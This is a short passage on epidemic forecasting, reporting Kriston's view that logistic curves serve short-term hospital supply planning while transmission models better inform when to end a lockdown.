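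Kriston notes that earlier studies found epidemic forecasts useful for a few weeks ahead at most. Over two weeks, a logistic curve can be good enough for planning hospital supplies, and it needs little more than the case counts. For deciding when to end a lockdown, a transmission model is more useful because it can compare the options, but its forecasts are only as good as its assumptions about how people will behave afterwards.
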